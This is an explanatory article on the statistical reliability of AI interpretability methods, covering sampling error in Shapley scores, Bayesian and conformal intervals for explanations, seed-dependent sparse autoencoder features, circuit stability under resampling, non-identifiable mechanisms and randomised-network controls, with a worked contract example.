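In the example of the contract governed by Illinois law, sentence A's Shapley value of 0.25 is the average of its effect without sentence B (0.4) and with it (0.1). A long prompt has too many possible orders to try them all, so a researcher would sample some at random. Each order gives 0.4 or 0.1 with equal chance. Both are 0.15 away from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.15. The standard error after $n$ random orders is

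$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 orders it is 0.015, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.22 to 0.28. Halving the interval takes 400 orders.

This assumes that the researcher can read the probability of "Illinois" directly. If the interface returns only text, each run shows just whether the model wrote "Illinois". The standard error for 100 orders then rises to about 0.066, and the interval widens to roughly 0.12 to 0.38.

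Neither interval accounts for bias, the error that remains however many samples the researcher takes. If the user wants to know what would happen without sentence A, the right number is 0.1, but sampling more random orders will only bring the estimate closer to 0.25.

### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach an interval to every score. They assume that the model's output on an altered copy $z$ of the input is

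$$f(z) = \phi \cdot z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

where $\phi$ holds the scores and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear fit. The weight $\pi(z)$ allows larger errors on copies that are less like the original. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each score, centred on the value that LIME or Kernel SHAP would have given. The 95 per cent credible interval is a range that contains the score with 95 per cent probability, if the assumptions hold.

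Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 altered copies and checking whether they contained the score calculated from 10,000 copies. The 95 per cent intervals did so 91.4 to 97.2 per cent of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9 to 98.4 per cent for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset. The intervals therefore indicated fairly accurately how far more sampling would move a score. All the models were image or tabular classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language models.

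The method also predicts how many more copies a user needs. After a first batch of $S$ copies, the number still needed for a 95 per cent margin of $W$ on either side is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,(W/1.96)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared error of the fit and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight. For images of a handwritten 4, the number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest margin tested and reached 20,000 at tighter ones. Any fixed number of copies would be wasteful for some inputs and too small for others.

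In the contract example, the best linear fit with equal weights misses every value by 0.075, so a margin of 0.02 would take about 216 deletions in total. With unlimited deletions, the interval around A's score would shrink to zero, but the fit would still miss every value by 0.075. BayesLIME reports the fit's error separately, which is useful because narrow intervals with a large error are a sign that separate scores don't suit the model. Reporting the error doesn't correct it, and Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods share LIME's weakness on strongly non-linear models.

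### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods use examples with known answers to set a threshold that provably keeps the average error on new examples below a chosen level. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) applies this idea to medical questions answered by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model scores each word in the question from 0 to 1 for its importance to the answer, and the explanation consists of the words that score above a threshold.

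Li and Huai set the threshold using $n$ questions on which human annotators had marked the essential words. They lower it until the explanations miss, on average, at most $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$ of the marked words. With 100 questions and $\alpha = 0.45$, this limit is 44.45 per cent. On a new question, the expected share of marked words that the explanation misses is then at most $\alpha$.

This guarantee holds however bad the model's scores are. If the scores were random, the threshold would drop until the explanations were long enough. With Gemini and $\alpha = 0.45$, the explanations on one dataset averaged 2.99 words. The other level Li and Huai tested, $\alpha = 0.8$, lets an explanation miss four-fifths of the marked words on average.

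The guarantee concerns plausibility, because it measures agreement with the annotators. It holds on average, so a particular explanation may miss every word they marked. It also requires the new questions to be statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones, and typing errors or ambiguous phrasing can violate this condition. Li and Huai offer a second version that tolerates a limited number of synonym replacements. The same mathematics could guarantee faithfulness if researchers set the threshold on answers whose causes they had planted, but the guarantee would cover only new cases of the same kind.

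### Features that change with the seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a 30 per cent overlap between the features of autoencoders for Llama 3 8B. It concludes that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's figure may come from the models, the dictionary sizes or the rules for matching features.

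Removing the unstable features hurt GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' labels also more often described surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so each autoencoder apparently divided that region differently.

It would be sensible to report a feature's reappearance rate beside its label. But a high rate doesn't show that the language model learned the feature, because some structure in the activations comes from the text itself.

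### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They used the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original one, repeating some prompts and leaving out others. They ran the whole search on 100 such datasets and compared the edges $E$ of each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

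$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average Jaccard index between circuits was about 0.56 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B). Two circuits of 100 edges each have this index if they share 72 edges (72 / 128). With paraphrased prompts the average was 0.80, but the two averages are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

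Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The circuits also depended on the settings. On one task, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086, although these circuits were small, with 10 to 33 edges.

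Better scoring can make circuits more stable. EAP-IG multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead proposes multiplying the gradient at each step by the change during that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, and often more so.

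Wording is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task with GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group but almost no shared edges between them. Averaging over both groups could hide this difference, and a larger sample of the same templates would not show what the model does with a new template. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways.

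They are less worried about extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. If the model's preference moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the score is 5 instead of the ideal 1, although the difference is tiny. Most of the extreme scores they examined arose in a similar way.

### When several mechanisms fit

Even unlimited data may not single out one explanation, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, gives a minimal example. A network has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0, so intervening on those units does not change the circuit's prediction.

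| | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, with A set to 1 | $X = 0$, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. A and B tie for smallest, and testing more inputs would not break the tie. The interventions in the last two columns break it, but in a large model, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

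In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per circuit. Many of these explanations are presumably minor variations, since circuits that differ by one connection count separately. But two different algorithms also passed a strict intervention test perfectly in the same network.

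It is unclear how this scales to language models. Wider networks had far more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. A language model is much wider and trained on far more tasks, and nobody can count its circuits.

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour from a model cares which of several equivalent explanations is right, though someone who only wants to predict the behaviour may not. Deleting A from the two-unit network would not change the answer, because B would still produce it, much as backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

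### The dead salmon and random controls

In a 2009 experiment, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance findings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of AI need similar safeguards, since probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible results on networks with random weights. Researchers should therefore state an alternative hypothesis and show that their finding beats it. The simplest alternative extends the weight-randomisation test for saliency maps to other methods. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real one:

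$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks does as well, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments show why guessing is too weak a comparison. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model, although the gap grew in later layers. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

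A probe can fail this test even when the information is present, because much of what it needs to recognise a noun is already in the token's vector and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add.

Passing is also limited evidence. In the two-unit network, a circuit with only A could easily beat random networks and still leave out half the mechanism. A probe could pass even if the model never used the information the probe detected. The paper calls correcting such false findings "a low bar" and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

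The result of a comparison with a randomised control also depends on which parts of the control are still trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores cannot confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. This is correct, but the trained features could still be meaningful, because each control kept some trained parts. In one version, a feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start.

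Researchers with access to the model's internals can run some controls with little compute. Randomly rotating a layer's activations, for example, takes at most one run.

### What a report of an explanation should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the assumptions behind a finding as well as the finding. For a language model, a useful report would state:

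- the output it explains, and the prompts and wordings it covers
- the method, its settings and the baseline
- how much of the model's behaviour the explanation fails to reproduce
- how much the result changes with new samples, seeds, wordings and settings
- which controls the researchers ran, and how the explanation compared with them
- which other explanations fit equally well
- whether the claim is about prediction, cause or mechanism

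For circuits, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resampled datasets. A stable circuit can still be unfaithful, since faithfulness scores can rank circuits wrongly and a search can return the same wrong circuit every time.

A short report on the contract could read: "We started from a prompt with none of the three sentences and added them in 100 random orders. Adding sentence A raised the probability of 'Illinois' by 0.25 on average (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.28). Removing A alone lowered it by only 0.1, because B also states that Illinois law applies. We tested one wording of the prompt and did not examine how the model uses either sentence."
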